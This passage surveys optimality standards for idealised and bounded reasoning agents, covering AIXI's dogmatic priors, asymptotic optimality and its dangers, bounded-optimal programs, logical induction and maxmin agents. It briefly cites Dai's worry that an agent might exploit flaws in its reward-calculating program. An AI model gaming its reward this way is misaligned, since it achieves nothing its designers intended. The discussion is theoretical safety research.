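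A policy of doing nothing is therefore Pareto optimal. The environments that punish particular programs lead to a similar conclusion, but one can dismiss them as unfair. A buddy environment can't be dismissed this way, because it treats all agents that take the same actions alike. It also has only finitely many states, so excluding complicated environments wouldn't remove it. By Wald's theorem, undominated choices maximise expected utility under some prior, but this rules nothing out if every choice is undominated.

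The worst case over all computable environments doesn't rank policies either. One of these environments is "hell", which gives a reward of 0 forever whatever the agent does, so every policy's worst-case value is 0. Minimax regret also leaves all deterministic policies tied, because for each one there is an environment where its first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this problem by taking the worst case only within each hypothesis.

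### Dependence on the universal machine

The weighted average does rank policies, but the ranking depends on which machine defines program length. This hardly matters for prediction. One universal machine can run another's programs using a compiler of fixed length, so switching machines changes a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. When a predictor with a universal prior forecasts a deterministic computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so switching machines changes that limit by at most a constant too.

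Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a false belief about actions it doesn't take. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

The main example is a "dogmatic prior", built from any universal prior and any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent does nothing, but becomes hell as soon as the agent does anything else. This environment has a weight of 1/2, and the original prior is scaled down to a total weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

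As long as the agent does nothing, the added environment and the original prior make the same predictions, so the added environment keeps a share 1/(1 + ε) of the agent's belief. If the agent deviates, it gets no reward in that environment and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore does nothing whenever it expects doing nothing to be worth more than ε. With ε at 0.01, it would accept 2% of the maximum reward forever rather than try anything else.

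The same construction works for any other computable policy. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, one dogmatic prior makes AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm whose expected reward isn't zero. But an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because a threat of future punishment can't deter it. A Bayesian agent that becomes ever more far-sighted also does well in the long run if its hypotheses are Markov decision processes in which it can recover from every mistake.

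A second construction, the "indifference prior", applies to agents that care about only the first m steps. With two possible actions, the machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key to flip the agent's actions. Since all keys are equally likely, the agent's actions no longer affect what it expects to see, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited resources, from taking any action.

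The Legg-Hutter measure has the same weakness. For any version of the measure, an AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score close to 0 while other policies score close to 1. Under one universal prior, doing nothing gets nearly the highest intelligence score of any policy.

These theorems prove that bad priors exist, but they don't show that any sensible choice would be one of them. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring short compilers to and from a standard machine would still leave the problem of choosing the standard, and it might not exclude dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, and the compiler in the other direction can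 be short if the favoured policy is simple. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This would replace an arbitrary prior with one shaped by evidence, though someone would still have to decide which sources are relevant.

If an agent instead treats the choice of machine as ambiguous and applies the maxmin rule to all universal priors, every policy's guaranteed value is again 0, because some of these priors put nearly all their weight on hell. The maxmin agent, like the expected utility maximiser, therefore has to exclude some priors before its rule is useful.

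### Optimality in the limit

Standards for long-run performance set the same requirement in each environment separately, so they avoid combining scores across environments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two such standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V*(t) be the highest value any policy could obtain from step t onwards, given what has happened so far, and let V(t) be the value the agent's own policy will obtain from there.

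- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(t) − V(t) tends to 0 in every environment in the class.
- A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V*(t) − V(t) over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows, in every environment in the class.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a shrinking share of its time.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose an agent can press "up" for a reward of 1/2 or "down" for nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" raises the reward for "down" to 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it keeps getting at most 1/2,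 although always pressing "down" would be worth at least 3/4.

The proof relies on the agent ceasing to explore at a definite time, and an agent that randomises doesn't have to. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability tends to 0, yet the agent never stops exploring for good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to design Inq, short for "inquisitive". Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and it considers exploratory plans of every length. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring tends to 0. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it doesn't become ever more far-sighted.

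| Agent | Strongly optimal? | Weakly optimal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic policies, in deterministic computable environments | None, for any computable discount function | Some, under geometric discounting, but none of them computable |
| AIXI | No | No |
| Thompson sampling | No | Yes |
| Inq | Yes, with a bounded horizon | Yes, with a bounded horizon |

Whether an agent can be weakly optimal also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the reward on step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Lattimore and Hutter show that in this case no policy of the kind they study is even weakly optimal. The agent would have to spend too much of its life exploring to detect an advantage that takes as long to unlock as it has already lived.

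AIXI fails both standards because it can rationally give up exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. At the start, trying action 1 once and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 from then on and never finds out if action 1 starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

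A maxmin agent whose credal set contains all these possibilities would explore even less. Action 0 guarantees 0.5, and any policy that ever tries action 1 is worth less if action 1 never gives a reward. So neither rule ensures good performance in the limit, and either kind of agent would need a separate reason to explore. Meulemans and colleagues note that adding exploration such as Thompson sampling can ease AIXI's difficulties with bad priors.

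### The cost of trying everything

An agent can be asymptotically optimal without doing well, because the benchmark V*(t) is the value of the best policy from the agent's current situation. Once an agent has fallen into a hell it can't leave, no policy can do better than its own, so it counts as optimal. The definitions also allow any behaviour during the first million steps.

The problem is worse than this. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, provided it can recognise infinitely many opportunities to do so. They assume that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that no sequence of actions has a value that approaches the maximum. Suppose the agent carried out such a plan only ten times. Another computable environment matches the true one exactly, except that carrying out the plan an eleventh time leads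 to heaven. The agent would never discover this, so it wouldn't be optimal there.

Some of those plans may be dangerous. If each attempt at one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. With probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its normal ability to act. The theorem doesn't require such a loss, though, and an agent that had found permanent safety would also count as incapacitated. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents.

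The danger arises because the standard doesn't depend on how likely each environment is. An expected utility maximiser can ignore the possibility that an eleventh jump off a cliff leads to heaven because the probability is tiny, and a maxmin agent can ignore it because good possibilities don't raise a minimum. An asymptotically optimal agent has to allow for it, however improbable it is. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring.

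Their proposed agent, Mentee, is judged against a mentor's performance rather than optimal performance. It explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on having a mentor who avoids disasters.

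### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's beliefs have a source of uncertainty besides its weights. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing predictions partway through a history, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. These programs' probabilities for what comes next add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that treating it as total ignorance about how the history continues is equally natural.

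Wyeth and Hutter interpret each hypothesis as defining a credal set of all complete distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. These distributions can divide the missing probability among the possible continuations in any way. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy with a Choquet integral, which extends the Choquet score to infinite histories. For bounded utilities, this integral equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set. The agent thus assumes the worst about the missing probability and averages over the rest. If no probability is missing, the integral is ordinary expected utility.

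Suppose, for example, that a hypothesis about the three-colour urn gives red a probability of 1/3 and "not red" a probability of 2/3, then makes no prediction about whether a ball that isn't red is black or yellow. The chance of black can then be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the agent has the usual Ellsberg preferences.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that this evaluation is equivalent to expected utility over a larger set of histories that includes unfinished ones. In the urn example, the unfinished history "not red" has probability 2/3. Its utility is that of its worst continuation, which is 0 for a bet on black and 1 for a bet on black-or-yellow. The same agent is therefore a maxmin agent over complete histories and an expected utility maximiser over the larger set. This covers both kinds of agent with one calculation, but it moves the minimum into the utility function. It also works only for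 credal sets that missing probability can produce, which excludes maxmin agents outside the Choquet family.

AIXI's standard value function is a special case of the Choquet integral. The two are equal whenever utility is the discounted sum of rewards and the possible rewards are finite in number, never negative and include 0. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same utility as dying. The equality can fail if 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward on step t is weighted by 2^(−t).

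| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The policies rank differently under the two interpretations. The possible rewards are 1 and 2, so an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance expects at least 1 per step after the predictions stop, and prefers action 2. Here the worst-case calculation is less pessimistic than the standard one.

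If rewards can be negative, death can be better than the worst continuation because it ends the agent's losses, and the Choquet integral then no longer matches the standard value function. More generally, someone who interprets missing probability as death can assign any utility to a life that ends at a particular point. The Choquet integral can't express most of these utilities, because it always gives an unfinished history the value of its worst continuation. For example, it can't represent an agent that would rather finish its task and die than finish it and live badly.

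Both interpretations require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent doesn't discount the future and gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button on step t. It should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal.

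Dai objected in 2002 that AIXI's real goals are hidden in the environment's program for calculating rewards, and that an agent might exploit flaws in that program, much as a drug user gets the reward without achieving anything. Wyeth and Hutter partly answer this objection by letting utility depend on anything in the agent's history of actions and observations. But people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after they die, and a utility function defined on the agent's history can't express those goals.

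Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. An agent could instead ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the weights of the others, as Solomonoff proposed. If the agent with the urn also had a hypothesis that gives each colour a probability of 1/3, it would use those probabilities after rescaling and be indifferent between the two bets in each pair. Neither pessimism nor rescaling protects an agent from a dogmatic prior, because such a prior assigns hell a definite probability and leaves no ignorance to reinterpret.

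## What optimal can mean for reasoners with limited computation

AIXI finishes all the computation it needs before its environment changes. A physical agent runs on a machine of limited speed and must act by a deadline, so its program's performance depends on how long it takes to choose as well as on what it chooses.

Suppose a fast program succeeds 60% of the time and takes 1 second, while a slow program succeeds 90% of the time and takes 10 seconds. If every task has a deadline of 5 seconds, the fast program is better, because the slow one never finishes in time. If every deadline is 20 seconds, the slow program is better. If the tasks have a mix of these deadlines, the slow program does better on average when more than two-thirds of them have the longer one. On a machine three times as fast, the slow program meets both deadlines and is better for every mix of tasks.

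Limits on computation also leave an agent unsure of things that follow from what it knows. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone has ten seconds to name the prime factors of 82,717 for a prize of £100. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the person accepts, so the laws of probability require them to be confident of it already. Nobody meets that standard. Storing the beliefs would also be difficult, since an agent with an opinion on every combination of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions may need more than a quadrillion probabilities.

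According to the textbook, expected utility theory specifies which act to choose but doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. A habit or an earlier plan can lead to the same act with little calculation. But some habits are better than others, and someone who builds an agent has to decide which to give it.

### The best program for a machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed optimising the agent's program instead of its individual actions. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program could instead search for the best way to choose each move in the time available, but that search also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

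A program l is bounded-optimal for a machine M if, among all the programs that M can run, it has the highest value of

Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over all environments E in a given class.

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when M runs l in E. Running time affects this utility because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. If a chess program is still searching when its clock runs out, it loses the game, and the history includes that loss.

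The definition can always be met, because it compares only programs the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given population of chess grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian turned to a simpler task to find a bounded-optimal program and prove that it is bounded-optimal. An automated mail sorter reads the postcode on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The sorter has several procedures for reading postcodes, each with a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected utility of following that procedure's recommendation. A program is a sequence of these procedures. The sorter runs them in order and, when it receives a signal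 that the next letter is arriving, acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the answer's value by c, the best program is the procedure that maximises quality minus c times running time. When the deadline is random, running procedures in sequence can do better than running any single one. If the deadline in the first example is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 20 seconds, the fast program alone succeeds 57% of the time and the slow one alone 45%. Running the fast one first and then the slow one succeeds 70.5% of the time, because the machine has an answer after 1 second and a better one after 11.

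Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best sequence of procedures that runs from lower to higher quality. This still leaves 2ⁿ candidates for n procedures, but an algorithm can find the best one by extending shorter sequences, without checking every candidate.

They then simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network that runs for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for 1 second and 99% for 5. At six letters a minute, the most productive rate, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less regular. The gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorter might gain more or less.

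A designer may also have to learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. If each learnt procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting sequence has a value at most ε + 2δ below that of the bounded-optimal program.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists usually avoid this kind of problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

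V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

V* is the lowest utility the program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times as much memory). So a program can be optimal even if a rival does better on equal hardware, as long as some fixed speed-up would let it catch up with every rival in all sufficiently complex environments. Another version uses the expected utility over the whole class instead of the minimum. Algorithms that are optimal in the usual sense, such as those that sort a list in the fewest steps up to a constant factor, are a special case.

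This allowance makes it possible to handle unknown deadlines. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, until time runs out. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the program designed for 8 seconds gives a result at least as good as any program that finishes in 5. Running all the programs up to and including that one takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same factor works for every deadline, because the next power of two is less than twice the deadline, and all the earlier runs together take less time than the last one.

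A single program on a faster machine can therefore match the best program for each deadline, and for each probability distribution over deadlines. The program needs a signal when time runs out. If there is no deadline but utility falls steadily as time passes, the program instead needs a target quality at which to stop, and the right target depends on how fast utility falls.

The construction varies only how utility depends on time and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The definition still requires a utility function, a class of environments and, for the average-case version, a probability for each environment, all of which Russell and Subramanian take as given. If those probabilities come from a dogmatic prior, a bounded-optimal program may do nothing, for the same reason that AIXI would. In Russell and Subramanian's setting, environments respond only to actions, so they cannot punish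 particular programs.

Wyeth, who assigns such definitions to the level of agent theory, objects that the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. We may then learn little about one machine from a theorem about another. The objection is weaker if someone can translate the program with only a constant slowdown, which the asymptotic definition is meant to ignore, and stronger if the machines differ in kind, for example if one runs thousands of calculations in parallel. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that good designs would stay the same over a fairly wide range of machines, provided these were neither so small that every change mattered nor so powerful that they could compute the ideal choice.

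The best program may also depend on what the machine has already worked out. A short rule can describe an environment that takes a lot of computation to predict, but AIXI's prior counts only the rule's length. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that this leaves out the savings from reusing the result of an earlier calculation. It proposes measuring a task by the shortest extra input that would let an agent, starting from its current state, reach a required level of performance within a fixed amount of work.

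Other recent work uses similar terms for different questions. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) keeps the prior, the utility function and the Bayesian objective fixed, and examines whether an algorithm can implement them. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent is "bounded" if its failure rate stays within a set limit relative to the optimal agent's, whatever computation it uses.

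### Prices for unproved statements

A designer who can't find the best program might instead build an agent that improves with experience. Such an agent needs a way to hold beliefs about mathematical facts it hasn't yet worked out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so by the laws of probability an agent should be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

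Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every mathematical statement, where a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a strategy, computable in polynomial time, for buying and selling shares. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits by trading with it while risking only a limited loss.

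The logical induction criterion is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't can always take some of the agent's money, so complete immunity would require knowing every theorem. A logical inductor may lose money too, but no efficient strategy can exploit it without limit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) reports that a computable logical inductor exists. The construction relies on the fact that any trader has some set of prices at which it won't trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader won't trade.

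Suppose a quick program generates a stream of true statements whose proofs are very long. A logical inductor's prices for these statements approach $1 well before the proofs arrive, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the shares cheaply and wait. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. A logical inductor can also price a statement that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. The prices of such statements converge to 50 cents. If they were usually much lower, the statements would be true and traders would profit by buying, and if they were usually much higher, the statements would be false and traders would profit by selling.

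A logical inductor can assign probabilities to what another program will do before proving it, and revise them as proofs come in. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot therefore treats an opponent whose cooperation is nearly provable just like one that is sure to defect.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. They also don't know whether it has good beliefs about impossible suppositions, which functional decision theory would need. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much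 computation a task will take.

### Learning which recommendations to trust

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. An agent that used its probabilities to maximise expected utility would need beliefs about what would happen if it took options that it doesn't take, and this is where the approach fails. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapted logical induction's market to choices. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the main results of both theories as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat the market.

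The agent faces a long series of decision problems. In each one it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid, and it aims only at the reward in the current problem. A hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option in each problem and attaches a promise, which is the reward it predicts. The theory applies to any chosen class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

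- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis's promise exceeds the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation. In those tests, the hypothesis must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Without the first requirement, an agent could estimate 1 every time and would never have to test anything. Without the second, it could estimate 0 and choose as it liked.

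Suppose each problem offers a choice between a stated payment x and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is a 1, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. Following the hypothesis "take the payment, and expect x" always yields the expected reward, so the agent's estimate can fall below x only finitely often. Following the hypothesis "take the bet, and expect slightly less than 1/2" yields more than expected on average, so the estimate must also approach at least 1/2. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards in the long run, the agent has to earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. It can do this only by almost always taking the bet when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above 1/2.

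The criterion also works in environments that respond to the agent's program. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact, including its own choice, would always find that the option it was going to reject was better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

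Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its entire balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance that adds up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero. A hypothesis can therefore keep promising more than the agent's estimate and still losing auctions only if it has lost its allowance in earlier tests.

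The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Without it, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second requirement.

If some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, and a hypothesis in the class can identify it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. The agent therefore learns to take only box B in repeated versions of Newcomb's problem. If an option has random payoffs with a computable average, the agent earns at least that average in the long run.

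Oesterheld and colleagues don't require low regret, because an agent with lower regret can earn less. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the chance that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4, while one that always takes option 2 earns 1/4. But if regret is measured against the better option with p held fixed, the first agent has a regret of 1/4 and the second has none.

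### Games between bounded agents

In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Either player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two boundedly rational inductive agents each average at least 0.2 in the long run. They also proved that, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.2 on average, some pair of such agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Two agents can therefore end up cooperating nearly all the time, even though each cares only about the current round.

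In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds and use a small share of rounds for testing. They test the hypothesis "defect, and expect 1" only in rounds when the other player also defects, so each test earns 0.2 instead of the expected 1, and the hypothesis's record gets steadily worse. The criterion allows this because it doesn't require tests to be representative. It also allows pairs of agents that earn barely more than 0.2 each, so cooperation is possible under the criterion but not guaranteed.

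Limits on memory can also make cooperation possible. If players with unlimited computation play a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

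### Finite time and the maxmin agent

| Standard | What it compares the agent with | What it guarantees in finite time | Can it represent a maxmin agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded optimality | Every program for one machine | The highest expected utility from the first step, if someone finds the program | Yes, if a minimum replaces the average |
| Asymptotic bounded optimality | Every program for the same machine, a constant factor slower | A match for every rival once environments are complex enough | Yes, the worst-case version uses a minimum |
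| Logical induction | Every polynomial-time trader | Very little | No, its beliefs converge to one distribution |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Every hypothesis in a class | Nothing by the criterion alone | Only in some environments |

Oesterheld and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their theory and bounded optimality. Bounded-optimal programs are generally hard to design, while their auction works for any class of hypotheses that a program can list, but only in the limit.

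The agent may take a very long time to approach the limit. In their example of an allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis promises and delivers 0.4 every time, the tenth would deliver the 0.5 it promises, and the rest promise nothing. If ties go to the earlier hypothesis, the tenth can't win an auction until its balance exceeds 0.4, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²), which also meets the conditions of the proof, it takes about 430 rounds. But the proof's upper bound on the agent's average overestimation over those 430 rounds is then 0.15, compared with 0.03 for the first allowance. Both agents satisfy the criterion, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer the faster one.

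Bounded optimality can accommodate a maxmin agent by scoring each program by its lowest expected utility over a credal set of distributions p. Suppose a designer must choose between the fast and slow programs and knows only that between 50% and 90% of tasks have the longer, 20-second deadline. The lowest expected utility is 0.6 for the fast program and 0.45 for the slow one, so a maxmin designer installs the fast program. A designer who maximises expected utility and believes that 70% of tasks have the longer deadline installs the slow program, which then has an expected utility of 0.63. If the machine can run the fast program first and the slow one afterwards, both designers choose that sequence, because it succeeds 60% of the time with the short deadline and 90% with the long one. The installed program need not calculate a minimum or an average.

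Saving computation by considering choices separately can hurt a maxmin agent more than an expected-utility maximiser. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* cites work by Camara showing that some choices become tractable when an agent can separate them into parts, which gives the agent a computational reason to consider each part on its own. If utility is proportional to money, an expected-utility maximiser loses nothing by considering the two $4 offers separately, because the expected values of the tickets add up. A maxmin agent that considers them separately misses the hedge between them.

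The effort of computation may also explain some of the Ellsberg choices without a credal set. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that people may value known odds for their own sake, because relying on them saves the effort of working out what the evidence implies about the unknown colours. Such people could be expected utility maximisers who care about more than the money. The explanation would apply less well to anyone who still chose red after working this out.

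Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices in logical induction converge to a single coherent probability distribution, so logical induction does not produce a lasting credal set. Even if the theorem prover can never prove or disprove a statement, the statement's price converges to a single value strictly between $0 and $1.

A boundedly rational inductive agent can behave like an expected-utility maximiser or a maxmin agent, depending on its environment. Suppose that each round it bets on red or black in a new three-colour urn, where a third of the balls are red. If someone who can predict its choice leaves out the black balls whenever it bets on black, it learns to bet on red and wins a third of the time, as a maxmin agent would. If 40% of the balls in every urn are black, it must win at least 40% of the time in the long run, so it learns to bet on black. A maxmin agent whose credal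 set always allowed any chance of black from 0 to 2/3 would keep betting on red, which would violate the criterion for bounded inductive rationality because the agent would never test the hypothesis "bet on black, and expect 0.39". The criterion permits either bet on the single draw in Ellsberg's original example.

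## Whether a maxmin agent can keep to its plans and approve of its own rule

Hammond's argument for expected utility requires an agent to approve in advance of the choices it will later make. An expected utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule always meets this requirement in environments that respond only to actions. A maxmin agent may not meet it. For example, a single announcement about the Ellsberg urn is enough to make such an agent abandon its plan.

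### An announcement about the urn

The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins $100. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins $100 if the bet is correct. Utility is proportional to money, and $100 has utility 1.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is equivalent to betting on black-or-yellow, and planning to bet on red is equivalent to betting on red-or-yellow. The minimum expected utility is 2/3 for the first plan and 1/3 for the second, so the agent plans to bet on black.

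It then hears that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. If the chance of black was b, it is now b/(b + 1/3), and the chance of red is (1/3)/(b + 1/3). As b rises from 0 to 2/3, the new chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3, and the new chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3.

| When the agent compares the bets | Lowest value of betting on black | Lowest value of betting on red |
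| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 |

The agent now prefers red, so it is not dynamically consistent. The announcement was one that its plan foresaw, and its tastes haven't changed.

This can't happen to an expected utility maximiser, because the prize on yellow adds the same amount to both plans, so the better plan always contains the better bet. For the maxmin agent, a bet on black does worst after the announcement if the urn has no black balls. Before the announcement, that urn was no worse for the agent than any other, because its plan also won on yellow.

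An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can make trades that are certain to lose money. Suppose it starts with a ticket on red-or-yellow. Before the draw, it will pay $10 to swap this for black-or-yellow, because the swap raises its minimum expected value from $33 to $57 after the fee. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another $10 to swap black for red. It ends up with what its first ticket would have paid, minus $10 if the ball is yellow and $20 if it isn't. Updating its credal set this way exposes a maxmin agent to such losses, which it would avoid if the set were fixed.

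### Refusing free information

An agent that does foresee the change can protect itself, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the protection is as absurd as the loss. Suppose the agent may bet before the announcement or wait for it. If it bets now, it takes black-or-yellow, which is worth at least 2/3. If it waits, it knows that it will bet on red, so waiting is worth only 1/3, the value of red-or-yellow. The agent therefore bets now, and would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing the announcement first.

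Their other main example concerns an agent with enough willpower to carry out its plan. In a version with these prizes, yellow pays nothing unless the agent pays a fee before the draw. If the fee is $30, the best plan is to pay it and bet on black, which is worth at least $67 − $30 = $37, compared with $33 for keeping the money and betting on red. If the fee is $40, the best plan is to keep the money and bet on red. Once the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, the fee affects neither the odds nor the prizes, so it is the kind of sunk cost that economists teach their students to ignore. Yet the agent bets on black if it has paid the fee and on red if it hasn't.

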